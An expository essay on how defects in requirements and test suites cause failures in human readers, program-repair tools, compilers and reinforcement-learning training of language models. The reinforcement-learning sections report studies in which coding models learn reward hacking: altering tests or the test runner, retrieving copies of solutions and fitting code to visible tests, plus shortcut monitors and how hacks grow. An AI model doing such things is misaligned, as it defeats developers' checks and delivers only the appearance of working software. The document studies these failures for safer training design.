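A false statement is harder for readers to repair than an ambiguous one, because they have to reject what the text says, whereas the intended meaning of an ambiguous sentence is usually among its possible readings. Mund and colleagues tested this with 41 students at the Technical University of Munich. The students had 45 minutes to write tests for three use cases (step-by-step descriptions of how somebody uses a system) from a real industrial specification, and they could not ask questions.

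About half of the students received a version of one use case that contained two false statements. The obvious one said that an error message would appear if the data were complete and valid, whereas in the correct version the system would import the data. The subtler one said that new records would become active after an automatic plausibility check, whereas in the correct version a case handler had to approve them and activate them by hand.

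Of the students with the false version, 80% noticed the obvious error but only 47% wrote a test for the correct behaviour. These percentages fit about 15 rated answers, which would mean 12 students noticed the error and 7 corrected it. Nobody noticed the subtle error or wrote a correct test for that behaviour. In the control group, every rated test was correct on both points.

About five students saw that something was wrong but still did not write the right test. In a workplace they would probably have asked somebody. Some students tried to ask questions at the beginning, despite the rule against it, and one wrote that she would have liked to ask the customer questions. The experiment tested how far readers get by noticing and inferring alone, so it probably understates how well they would do if they could ask a customer. This applies mainly to the obvious error, because people do not ask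 about an error they haven't seen.

Better knowledge of the business made little difference in this small sample. Just before the task, half of the students heard a briefing from the point of view of a long-serving employee, which included the correct behaviour in both places. Among students who then received the false version, 83% of those who had heard the briefing noticed the obvious error and 50% corrected it, compared with 78% and 44% of those who had not. The groups had only about six and nine students, so these differences amount to less than one person. None of the students who had heard the briefing noticed the subtle error, even though they had just been told that a person does the approving.

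Mund and colleagues warn that their participants were students, that the tests were generally poor, and that a short briefing cannot replace years of experience. An employee who had approved such records every day might well have objected. They also tried only two false statements. But the difference between the two makes sense, because a reader can tell from the text alone that an error message for valid data defeats the purpose of an import feature. An automatic check is a reasonable feature, just not the one the customer wanted. The wrong signs that escaped review at Bosch were similar to the automatic check.

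The students were writing tests, so their misunderstandings would have become part of the checker. A test based on the subtle error would require records to become active after the automatic check, so it would fail a program that correctly waited for the case handler.

### Clumsy wording

Textbooks on requirements warn against many kinds of wording, and experiments have tested two of them. The first is negation. In the same study, Mund and colleagues rewrote five requirements in negative form without changing their meaning. For example, "The user must enter at least one character" became a rule that the user is not allowed to enter zero characters. Of the tests that addressed these requirements, 93% were correct with the negative wording and 90% with the positive wording. The students found the tasks equally difficult with both wordings.

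They left more of the negative requirements untested, 51% versus 38%. The difference was not statistically significant, but it would matter if it were real, because skipping a requirement leaves a gap in the test suite even though the reader hasn't misunderstood it.

The second is the passive voice, which can hide who is supposed to do something. "All transaction details shall be obtained" does not mention the system that must obtain them. Femmer and colleagues tested the effect in 2014 with 15 university students. *A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (Frattini, Fucci and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment and reanalyses its data. Each student drew a diagram of each of seven one-sentence requirements, showing the people and things involved and the links between them. Students given active sentences missed 4.1 links on average over the seven diagrams, and those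 given passive sentences missed 7.9. The groups did not differ significantly in how many people or things they missed.

The original analysis did not account for participants' skill, and each person saw only one kind of sentence. If the passive group happened to contain weaker students, the analysis would have attributed their errors to the passive voice. Frattini, Fucci and colleagues built a statistical model that accounted for differences between participants and between requirements. It also accounted for the fact that anyone who leaves out a person or thing must leave out its links too. In this model, the effect of the passive voice was smaller and no longer clearly distinguishable from zero.

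*Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses* (Frattini, Fischbach and colleagues, 2024) compares this result with a later experiment in which 25 participants, mostly from industry, each worked with both active and passive sentences. In the reanalysis of the first experiment, the passive voice leads to more missing links in about 34% of cases, fewer in 17% and the same number in 48%. The corresponding figures for the later experiment are 45%, 25% and 30%. Passive wording is therefore more likely to increase the number of missing links than to reduce it, but in both experiments the number increased in fewer than half of the cases.

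Both experiments may exaggerate the harm. In the first, participants saw each requirement as a single sentence, without the surrounding document. Krisch and Houdek asked car industry experts to judge passive sentences from requirements documents. Frattini, Fucci and colleagues report that the experts generally found these sentences unproblematic, because the neighbouring text often supplied what the sentence left out.

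### When the reader's guess causes the failure

The same habit that makes most ambiguities harmless can be dangerous. Kamsties, Berry and Paech take an example from Parnas, Asmis and Madey, in which pumps must shut off if the water level in a tank "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The level varies continually, so the condition could apply to the mean level over the past four seconds, the median, the root mean square (the square root of the average squared level) or the minimum. The software engineers did not notice the ambiguity and assumed the minimum, so the pumps would shut off only if the level had stayed above 100 metres throughout the four seconds.

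Large, rapid waves make this dangerous. Suppose the surface at the sensor rises and falls smoothly between 99 and 107 metres every two seconds. The mean and the median are both 103 metres and the root mean square is slightly higher, so the pumps would stop under any of these three interpretations. But the minimum over any four seconds is 99 metres, which is below 100, so under that interpretation the pumps keep running for as long as the waves continue.

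This was probably the natural reading for the programmers, and it is close to the literal one in everyday English. In many other branches of engineering, according to Kamsties, Berry and Paech, the standard interpretation would be the root mean square. Readers adopt the interpretation their background suggests before they notice that the sentence is ambiguous. If the writer has a different background, that interpretation may be wrong, and nothing in the sentence reveals the mistake.

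Berry (2007), in *Ambiguity in NL Requirements Documents*, calls this subconscious, or unconscious, disambiguation and credits the idea to Donald Gause. The same mental process explains both the agreement among the engineers in Ribeiro's three projects and the pumps. It does harm only when the reader's first interpretation differs from what the customer intended.

Careful inspection still leaves many ambiguities undetected. Kamsties, Berry and Paech report that in student experiments related to the Tamagotchi study, participants who built formal models detected only 9% of the ambiguities. Teams of three who inspected the document with a checklist found 18%, and a technique tailored to the type of software raised this to 25%. Kamsties, Berry and Paech did not think it necessary to find every ambiguity, because the participants who built models had interpreted 72% correctly. That is reassuring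 for a toy, but in a system that controls pumps, the remaining 28% could include an ambiguity that affects how the pumps operate.

A wrong reading is also harder to correct once it has become a formal model. The customer's experts knew what the original sentence was supposed to mean, but they often cannot read a formal language well enough to see that the meaning has changed. A customer who does not program has much the same difficulty with a test suite.

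Developers may also be less careful with a document that looks good. The contractor on the cancelled project distrusted the requirements from the beginning, so it asked about them. De Bruijn and Dekkers speculate that a specification with a better reputation could give readers false confidence, so they would question it less and miss more problems. Nobody appears to have tested this. If it is true, developers could be worse at repairing the defects that remain in documents with low defect rates.

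Leaving nothing to the reader's judgement takes time and can make some requirements too strict. De Bruijn and Dekkers rewrote five of the ambiguous requirements according to a published set of rules, which took half a day and increased their average length from 25 words to 46. The panel then agreed on the meaning of four of them. The fifth was still ambiguous because of a vague word, and making it precise would have prescribed a particular solution, leaving less freedom of design than the customer required.

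Human readers seem to be best at repairing ambiguity and awkward wording, as long as they share the writer's background or can ask questions. Low traced failure rates for these defects therefore reflect the readers' skill as much as the quality of the documents. Readers are much less likely to catch a false statement that sounds plausible, so their repairs do less to lower the recorded failure rate for that kind of defect. Omissions are the hardest to judge, because developers may fill the gaps without comment or later accept the resulting failures as their own mistakes. In the water tank case, the engineers supplied the dangerous reading themselves when the sentence did not require it, and a failure log could easily have recorded the result as a programming error.

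## How reinforcement learning turns a gap into behaviour

The engineers who misread the water-level requirement settled on one meaning and wrote one program, whereas a policy in training attempts the same task many times. If one attempt passes because of a gap in the tests, training makes similar attempts more likely, even if no developer would have read the task that way.

Many gaps never change a policy's behaviour, because four conditions must all hold first. The policy must have the access and ability to carry out the behaviour that exploits the gap. At least one attempt must find that behaviour. The behaviour must earn more reward than a genuine attempt at the task. And people must leave the gap open long enough for the extra reward to have an effect. A document defect rate counts gaps whether or not they meet these conditions, so a specification with a single gap may produce more hacks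 than one with many.

### One round of training

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a fairly typical training loop in *Maco-RL*. They trained agents on several kinds of software and office work at once. Each update used eight attempts at each of 32 tasks, 256 in all. On the software tasks, an attempt normally scored 1 if it passed all the required tests and 0 otherwise. The training system then compared each attempt with the others at the same task and adjusted the model to make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

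The result of this comparison is the attempt's "advantage". A common formula, given in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), is the attempt's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in a group of eight passes by a hack and the other seven fail, the average is 0.125, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and the hack's advantage is about 2.65. If six of the other seven attempts pass honestly, the average rises to 0.875 and the hack's advantage falls to 0.38, the same as for each honest pass. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy.

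Maco-RL applies the advantage to everything the model wrote during an attempt, so when a hack succeeds, the update also reinforces whatever else the model did in that attempt. An honest fix with a bug that the tests miss gets the same credit as a correct one.

### Reaching a gap and finding it

A policy that can only submit a short function can't change the tests, and one without network access can't look up a published fix. Engineers can therefore prevent a policy from exploiting some gaps by restricting what it can do before training starts. For the tasks in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report on reward design for coding agents, Alibaba's Qwen team deleted project history that would have revealed the fix and cut off network access where the task didn't need it.

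A model's ability also limits which exploits it can find. In *Investigating reward hacking*, a write-up of experiments by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, Llama models were much worse at finding exploits than Qwen models, even when prompted to look for them.

For a reachable gap, the chance of discovery depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of exploiting the gap, the chance of at least one find in *N* attempts is

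1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.001 of exploiting the gap, the chance of at least one exploit is about 6% after 64 attempts and 99.8% after 6,400. At 256 attempts per update, 6,400 attempts take only 25 updates. A human project usually implements a requirement once, so a developer with the same *p* would exploit the gap in about one project in a thousand.

The formula is very sensitive to *p*, which engineers rarely know. If *p* is one in a million, 6,400 attempts have less than a 1% chance of finding the gap, and reaching a 95% chance takes about three million attempts. The formula also assumes that every attempt could exploit the same gap. If only one task has the gap, and the policy makes eight attempts each time that task comes up, the task would have to come up 800 times to give 6,400 attempts. Finding the gap once may also change little, because one update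 usually moves the policy only slightly. The policy may have to find the same behaviour many times before it produces it regularly.

EleutherAI's experiments suggest that *p* can be very low for a model that isn't looking for hacks. Their collection has about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, each with a faulty checker that accepts it. A secure checker shows which passes are genuine. The problem descriptions contain hints from which a model could in principle work out the exploit, but Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly told them to look for hacks. In one run, the difference between the faulty and secure checkers' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Some of that growth came from programs that had bugs the faulty checkers missed but weren't attempted hacks.

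EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When prompted to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still exploited the checker in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to find the gaps but differed in how often they tried. The chance *p* therefore depends on the model and the prompt as well as the specification, so a list of defects is not enough to determine it.

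Other models and environments have given different results. Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of hackable coding environments, and both models reliably learned to hack. Qwen models also learned to hack in *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment for reward hacking. Qwen3-8B's hacking rate rose from 3% after fine-tuning on synthetic data to 17% after reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rose from 4% before either kind of training to 41% after both. These rates come from a separate set of programming problems, so the models were hacking on tasks beyond those used in training. The comparison with EleutherAI's result is uncertain, because the fine-tuning may have changed how readily the models tried hacks before reinforcement learning began.

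### How a rare hack becomes common

Once a policy has found a hack, its growth depends on how well honest attempts do. A simplified model makes this clear. Suppose that hacks always pass, honest attempts pass with probability *s*, and each round of training reweights the two behaviours by their success rates. If a share *h* of attempts are hacks, the share in the next round is

*h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)*s*)

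The odds of hacking, *h* / (1 − *h*), therefore grow by a factor of 1/*s* per round. Suppose hacks start at 0.1% of attempts and *s* is 0.3. Over six rounds, the odds grow by a factor of about 1,370, from about 0.001 to about 1.37, and hacks come to make up about 58% of attempts. If *s* is 1, honest attempts earn as much reward as hacks, and hacks stay at 0.1% of attempts.

| Honest attempts that pass (*s*) | Growth in the odds of hacking per round | Rounds for hacks to go from 0.1% to a majority |
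|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 3 |
| 30% | 3.3 times | 6 |
| 60% | 1.7 times | 14 |
| 90% | 1.1 times | 66 |
| 100% | none | never |

The same gap is thus far more dangerous on a task the policy can't yet do. One specification defect can also make another worse. If over-strict tests reject half of the honest solutions that would otherwise pass, *s* falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and hacks become the majority after four rounds instead of six. If a hack passes only with probability *q*, its odds relative to honest work are multiplied by *q*/*s* each round, so it dies out when honest work passes more often than it does.

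The model assumes that there is one kind of hack, that all tasks are equally hard and that honest attempts don't improve. In practice, training normally raises *s*, which slows the hack's growth. Real updates usually change the policy much less than a full reweighting, so one round in the model may correspond to many updates. A neural network also doesn't store behaviours separately, so what it learns on one task can spread to others or fail to. The model is useful for judging whether a hack will grow and which hacks will grow fastest, but not for predicting the number of training steps.

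In one early run of the Maco-RL experiments, the policy exploited exposed copies of the reference solution in 12.33% of its attempts at tasks that involved adding features to existing software. These hacks made up 42.84% of the attempts that earned reward, so they earned reward about 5.3 times as often as the other attempts. Reweighting attempts by success would raise the share of hacks from 12.33% to 42.84% in one round, and to about 80% in the next if the ratio stayed the same.

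Honest attempts at such tasks rarely succeeded. In a screening of 3,096 tasks, none of the eight attempts succeeded on 82.66% of them. However, Zhang and colleagues pooled different tasks in their hacking figures, so some of the difference could arise if the exposed copies happened to be in easier tasks. They also do not report how the share changed over the run.

*The Verification Horizon* gives more detailed figures on which shortcuts earn reward. After closing the leaks it knew about, the Qwen team used an automated reviewer to look for suspicious behaviour in the attempts of one of its models.

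| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the program that runs the tests | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Altering the tests | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Tailoring the fix to the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| All attempts | – | 59.99% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |
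| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |

Five of the seven behaviours passed less often than the average attempt. In the simplified model, each round would cut the odds of altering the program that runs the tests by about a third and raise the odds of retrieving a copy of the solution by about a fifth. Retrieval would therefore make up most attempts after 16 rounds.

These figures are associations across all the tasks, whereas training compares attempts at the same task. An agent may tamper with the tests mainly when stuck on a hard problem. Tampering could then have a low pass rate overall and still bring a higher reward than the alternatives on that problem. A below-average pass rate is therefore encouraging, but it does not prove that the behaviour will disappear.

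### Wrong programs written in good faith

Many gaps in tests let through ordinary mistakes rather than tricks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested what happens when models are trained on tests with these gaps. Rajan's earlier audit had shown that popular training tasks accept wrong solutions. Rajan had called an experiment like Zhang's the natural next step, and later cited its result.

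Zhang trained a small Qwen coding model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 250 short Python problems. In half of the runs, the reward came from the original tests, about three per problem. In the other half, it came from a larger set of about 105 per problem, and everything else was the same. Zhang ran each version five times, for 400 steps each, and preregistered the main comparison and its criteria.

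On 292 problems kept out of training, the models trained with the larger test set did better by 0.20 percentage points (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The whole interval is below the 1.5-point limit that Zhang had set in advance for calling the original tests harmless.

The original tests rewarded some wrong programs. About 15% of the attempts that passed them failed the larger set. Zhang checked all 2,821 of these failures and judged that 48% contained genuine errors. The rest failed for other reasons, such as mistakes in the extra tests. But the 15% failure rate barely changed during training. It also did not grow in 800-step runs with two other small models, although for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a rise of a few points.

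These mistakes did not spread, because a wrong program that passes scores 1, the same as a correct one (the *s* = 1 row of the table). In about 12% of the groups with any pass, every passing attempt failed the larger test set, so all the positive advantage went to wrong programs, but the share of such groups didn't grow. The untrained models already made most of the same persistent mistakes, and Zhang found no sign of a common trick. In the largest cluster of persistent errors, all 55 programs with confirmed mistakes were different.

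A rate measured before training was therefore a good guide to this kind of gap. Zhang sampled programs from the untrained model and measured, for each problem, what share of those that passed the original tests failed the larger set. These rates closely matched where training later rewarded wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80). The tests kept accepting faulty code, but training did not make the problem noticeably worse.

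The result covers small models, short problems and fairly short runs, and larger tasks leave more room for tricks. Rajan ran 873 patches from attempts that developers had kept as training data because the attempts passed their tests. AI reviewers judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong fixes. Some were partial repairs, but at least one checked for the exact input the test used. Keeping only the attempts that pass amounts to one round of the simplified model, so both honest mistakes and tricks reached the model trained on this data.

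### Errors that reward the same trick on every task

Training had a much larger effect when one simple behaviour could get wrong answers past the checker on every problem. Egashira and colleagues built faulty checkers for sums of decimal numbers. The models' accuracy started at about 20% and rose to about 90% with a correct checker. One faulty checker also accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The models learned to begin with that word but mostly still reasoned correctly, and their accuracy levelled off below what they reached with the correct checker. Another accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The models learned to write something that looked like a program and then make up its output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

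To find out why, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many different three-word phrases. When a phrase was common at the start, accuracy collapsed if the phrase usually came with wrong answers, but only levelled off if it usually came with right ones. Rare phrases that came with wrong answers became even rarer and did no harm. The simplified model is wrong about these rare phrases, since it predicts that a phrase that always earns reward will spread as long as honest attempts sometimes fail. Apparently the push towards correct answers was stronger than the occasional reward for the phrase.

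The checker's average error rate did not predict these outcomes. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of training with noisy rewards, wrong answers die out if the checker accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones, and take over if it accepts a smaller share. In the first case, the checker's errors only slow the process. Training with a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones should therefore still produce a good policy.

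But this analysis treats the two shares as fixed, and a policy can change them by learning which wrong answers pass. Another of the faulty checkers accepted answers that were close to the right one. Within about 50 steps it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, so right and wrong answers earned almost the same reward and accuracy stopped improving. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted errors by allowing them on only one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but final accuracy was worse. An audit of the specification before training would have ranked these two checkers in the wrong order.

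Checkers that rejected correct answers did less damage. They mostly delayed learning and seldom prevented it, because the models found a form of answer that the checker would accept. In an extreme case, where the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while another model, OLMo, learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector. Over-strict requirements can therefore produce strange behaviour. If a checker rejects everything the policy can produce, the policy learns nothing from that task.

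Each of Zhang's programming problems had its own mistakes, and learning one was no help on the next problem. EleutherAI also used varied exploits, of 26 kinds, and suspected that Qwen models do not easily carry a habit of hacking from one problem to another. The exposed solutions in the Maco-RL run, by contrast, rewarded much the same behaviour on many tasks. This difference may explain the different results, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. If it does, one gap that recurs across a hundred tasks is more dangerous than a hundred unrelated gaps, even though both add the same amount to a document defect rate.

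### Gaps that stay open

A fixed test suite that accepts a wrong program once will accept it on every later attempt. Zhang contrasts these repeated errors with random ones, which average out over many attempts, and cites earlier work in which random errors in as many as 15% of the rewards did little harm.

The Qwen team closed the leaks it knew about, then trained one of its models without penalising the shortcuts that remained. On three collections of software tasks, an average of 28.57% of this model's attempts passed but were flagged by a shortcut monitor, and 40.22% passed without being flagged. Late in the run, the rate of unflagged passes fell sharply while the overall pass rate stayed high, so the reward alone would not have revealed the problem. In a run that penalised the shortcuts and updated the monitor as new ones appeared, 0.56% of attempts passed but were flagged, and 60.53%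 passed without being flagged. The monitor focused on searches for the original fix, which include the most highly rewarded behaviour in the table. A flagged attempt can still contain a sound fix, so the 28.57% may include some working software.

Zhang and colleagues removed the exposed solutions once they found them, so their figures do not show how far that hack would have spread.

Egashira and colleagues alternated a faulty checker with a correct one to measure how often a policy needs an accurate score to counteract a remaining gap. When the faulty checker only made accuracy level off, using the correct one on every tenth step was enough to recover most of the lost accuracy. When the faulty checker caused a collapse, they had to use the correct one on every second step to prevent it.

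## Earlier programs that took specifications literally

Software tools exploited gaps in specifications long before anyone trained language models with reinforcement learning. Program-repair tools search for a code change that passes a test suite. Optimizing compilers rewrite code in any way the rules of the language allow, and synthesizers construct a program from a logical formula. These tools show what happens when a program receives a specification but has no access to the intent behind it, although they do not learn from one task to the next as a reinforcement learning policy does. Researchers have also compared repair tools with people on the same faulty programs.

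### Students and repair tools

Smith, Barr and colleagues published that comparison in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). About 200 students in an introductory course at the University of California, Davis, had to write six small C programs, such as one that finds the median of three numbers. The instructor's versions were 13 to 24 lines long. The students' submissions included 998 different faulty versions. For each of these, Smith and colleagues used the same student's final submission as the human fix.

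Each assignment had two independent test suites. For one, the instructor wrote six to nine tests based on the assignment text. The other came mostly from KLEE, a tool that generates test inputs automatically, and covered every branch of the instructor's solution. One suite could therefore guide a repair while the other was held out and used only to check the result.

For the comparison with students, the instructor's tests guided the repairs. The two tools were GenProg, which had once repaired a sorting program by making it always return an empty list, and TrpAutoRepair, which tries random single edits. Both can only delete code or copy it from elsewhere in the same program. Each tool made 62,240 attempts on the 778 versions that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. GenProg found a passing patch for 59.9% of these versions and TrpAutoRepair for 57.1%.

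Most of these patches overfitted, meaning they passed the tests used to build them but failed others for the same task. The median patch from each tool passed 75.0% of the held-out tests, and the means were 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair. The students' final programs also failed held-out tests. Their median score was slightly better than the tools', but the difference was not statistically significant. The text and a figure caption are inconsistent about whether GenProg's mean was above or below the students', but that difference was not significant either.

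The students understood the task, yet they did little better than tools with no understanding of it. This seems to count against the idea that human defect rates understate failure under an optimizer, but the two groups worked under different conditions. The students had the written assignment, which the course staff had worked to make clear, whereas the tools had only the tests. After each submission, an automatic grader showed the students how many tests their program had passed, but not which ones or what they contained. The tools ran the tests directly and used the results to select which lines to edit.

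The students also had a reason to maximize their score, since their grade was proportional to the number of tests passed. But it is hard to tailor a program to a secret test, so most of their failures on the held-out tests were probably ordinary mistakes. A tool can get the same score with an edit that happens to satisfy a few particular inputs.

Both differences should have helped the students write more general programs, so their poor results need another explanation. The obvious one is that they were beginners, and experienced developers might have done much better. Some of the students' final submissions were also still incorrect, and a student who ran out of time would lower the human average without having overfitted. The lack of a significant difference also does not prove that the groups were equal. The study shows that beginners can do about as badly as a crude search when the tests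 are sparse, but it cannot support a conversion factor between professional developers and an optimizer.

### A median program that returns the largest number

One nearly correct student program was supposed to return the median of three numbers, but it returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. For this example, Smith and colleagues swapped the roles of the two test suites, using the generated tests to guide GenProg and holding out the instructor's tests.

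One of GenProg's patches returns the first number if that number equals either of the others, or if it is larger than the third and smaller than the second. Otherwise, if the second number is smaller than the first, the patch returns the third. The student's original checks handle the remaining cases correctly. The first six rows below are the generated tests, and the last two are held-out tests.

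| Inputs | Correct median | Patched program returns | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | First equals second |
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | Second is smaller than first, so it returns the third |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | First equals second |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | First equals third |
| 0, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | Third lies between the other two |
| 0, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Second lies between the other two |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 8 | Second is smaller than first, so it returns the third |
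| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 2 | Second is smaller than first, so it returns the third |

The patch passes all six generated tests because the second number is smaller than the first in only one of them, and in that test the third number happens to be the median. In general, when the second number is smaller than the first, any of the three could be the median. The patched program passes five of the instructor's seven tests, one fewer than the student's faulty version.

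With a different random seed and the same tests, GenProg produced a program that returns the third number whenever neither of the first two is the median. This program is right for every input. Smith and colleagues describe the equality checks it inherited from the student as incorrect, but if two of three numbers are equal, the repeated value is the median. The gap in the tests was the same in both runs, and it led to a faulty program only when the search happened to reach a bad patch first.

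For both tools, patches built with the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built with the instructor's tests did on the generated ones. Patches also generalised less well when a tool received only a quarter or half of the instructor's tests. If a program already passed most of its tests before the repair, patches tended to break at least as much hidden behaviour as they fixed. The failure rate in such an experiment therefore depends on the tool, the test suite and the starting program.

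### Repairs to real Java software

Student exercises are tiny, so in *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, Motwani, Soto and colleagues repeated the experiment with four repair tools on 357 real defects from five open-source Java projects. Three of the tools made 20 attempts at each defect, with up to four hours per attempt, and the fourth, SimFix, made one attempt of up to five hours. The projects' own tests guided the repairs, and at least one tool found a patch that passed them for 106 defects.

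Motwani and colleagues generated held-out tests by recording how the developers' repaired version behaved. They could make sufficiently thorough suites for 71 of the 106 defects. Averaged over the four tools, 74.1% of patches failed at least one held-out test, ranging from 53.9% for SimFix, which draws on patterns found in earlier human fixes, to 86.2% for Par, which applies 12 fixed templates.

Most patches failed only a few of the held-out tests, and the average patched program passed about 96% of them. But the faulty programs had passed 98.3% on average before patching, so a patched program with a score of 96% could be worse than the original. Across 137 combinations of tool and defect, the tool's best patch improved the program in 48, made no difference in 50 and made it worse in 39.

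These figures have no human baseline, because the developers' fix defines the right answer and so passes every held-out test. The method also favours patches that behave like the developers' own, as Motwani and colleagues acknowledge. A generated test may record an incidental detail and fail a patch that differs only in that detail. A patch that passes may also be wrong in some way that the held-out tests do not cover.

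The 74.1% doesn't transfer directly to a trained language model, because a repair tool has limits that should make its failure rate lower. It stops when it finds a passing patch and starts afresh on the next bug, so successful tricks don't become more common over time. It can't change the tests or look up a published fix, and unlike a language model, it can't write deliberate attacks on a test suite.

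However, the tools are also bad at writing correct fixes. If a tool rarely finds a correct patch, most of the patches that pass will be wrong even if the test suite has only modest gaps. With the same tests, a capable model that usually solves the task honestly could have a much lower share of wrong patches among those that pass. In Zhang's experiment on short Python problems, for example, only about 15% of the passing attempts failed the larger test set. The repair results show that tests from working projects can let through a great many wrong patches, but they are weaker evidence about how often a trained model would submit one.

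### Compilers and undefined behaviour

A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and an optimizing compiler also rewrites it to run faster. The C standard defines what most programs mean but deliberately leaves some operations undefined, such as dividing by zero, reading through a null pointer (an address that refers to no object) and adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store. If a program performs one of these operations, the standard allows the compiled program to do anything. Compilers therefore don't have to add safety checks that would slow down every program.

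Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, studied how compilers can delete safety checks, a behavior that surprised many programmers. Suppose a program must refuse any integer `x` so large that adding 100 to it would overflow. On common processors the sum wraps round to a negative number, so a programmer might write the check `x + 100 < x`. But compilers optimize on the assumption that a program never does anything undefined, such as this overflow. The compiler may therefore treat the check as always false and delete it, and the program then accepts the numbers it was supposed to refuse.

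The standard deliberately did not define the result of an overflow. Programmers relied on what they knew of their machines to predict it, much as developers use experience to fill an unintended omission in a requirements document. Compiler writers used the lack of a definition to make programs faster.

The effect on security can be serious. Linux kernel code read data through a pointer before checking whether the pointer was null. This was a mild bug, because the check would still have stopped an attack. But reading through a null pointer is undefined, so the compiler gcc treated the pointer as valid and removed the check, which allowed attackers to gain extra privileges.

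Wang and colleagues built a tool called STACK to find code that a compiler could discard for this reason. Over about nine months they reported its findings to the developers of programs such as the Linux kernel and the Postgres database, who confirmed and fixed 160 new bugs. Some of these bugs would have caused trouble even without optimization. STACK also flagged at least one piece of code in 3,471 (40%) of the 8,575 Debian Linux packages that contain C or C++. These reports are unconfirmed, but the tool seems to have been fairly accurate. The developers of the security software Kerberos confirmed all 11 of its reports, and only 4 of the 68 for Postgres concerned redundant code that needed no fix.

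Wang and colleagues also gave six vulnerable checks to compilers of different ages. These are the results for gcc:

| Version of gcc | Year of release | Checks discarded, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 2.95.3 | 2001 | 1 |
| 3.4.6 | 2006 | 2 |
| 4.2.1 | 2007 | 3 |
| 4.8.1 | 2013 | 5 |

The six checks were the same each time, so the increase came from the compiler. The increase was not entirely steady, since version 4.2.1 kept a null-pointer check that version 3.4.6 had discarded. But the trend supports DeepMind's point that a better algorithm may exploit a fault that a weaker one would never find.

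Wang and colleagues call code a "time bomb" if a compiler is free to discard it but none of the compilers they tested did. They counted 26 time bombs in Postgres. One was the developers' fix for an earlier bug that STACK had helped to find. The developers had rejected a simpler patch in favour of a check that relied on negating the most negative integer, which is also undefined. None of the 26 would have appeared in a record of failures at the time, so a traced failure rate from that record would have been too low for any later compiler that could discard them.

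Compilers are a much less direct analogy for training than repair tools are, because people write the optimizations and decide which of the standard's permissions to use. A compiler makes no trial attempts and receives no reward from tests. Users can also change some of the rules. For example, a gcc option makes signed integers wrap round, with some loss of speed, although such options cover only some kinds of undefined behaviour. The compiler evidence shows that a literal reading can turn harmless omissions into failures, and that the number of failures can rise as optimizers improve. We can't use it to estimate how likely a policy is to find a particular gap.

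### Controllers that break their own assumptions

In reactive synthesis, an engineer writes a logical formula, and a tool constructs a controller (a program that continually responds to its environment) that is guaranteed to satisfy the formula. The formula usually has the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system does what it should". This statement is also true whenever the environment doesn't behave as assumed, so a controller can satisfy it by making the environment violate the assumptions, even if the system then doesn't do what it should.

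*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls separate the rows at both ends, so a robot can change rows only through the two middle cells. The first robot must keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners. The engineer has to assume that the second will keep returning to the lower left and upper right, because the first robot's task would be impossible if the second parked in the middle.

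The engineer expects the robots to take turns in the middle, and a controller that waits for the other robot to pass would satisfy the formula. The synthesis tool slugs instead produced a controller that blocks the other robot. Once the second robot moves to the upper row, the first robot goes to the lower left corner and stays there forever. The second robot can then never return to that corner, so the assumption is false and the formula is satisfied, even though the first robot has stopped visiting its own corners. If the second robot doesn't set off at the start, the first one parks in the middle passage instead.

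Majumdar and colleagues report that tools such as slugs regularly produce controllers of this kind. The researchers changed the synthesis method so that, at every point in a run, the environment must still be able to meet its assumptions. The tool then finds the strategy of taking turns. This condition can't be added to the original formula, because the formula describes single runs and the condition depends on what could have happened on other runs. A checker that judges one run at a time would have the same limitation, so even an engineer who knew exactly what was missing could not fix it by adding another such check.

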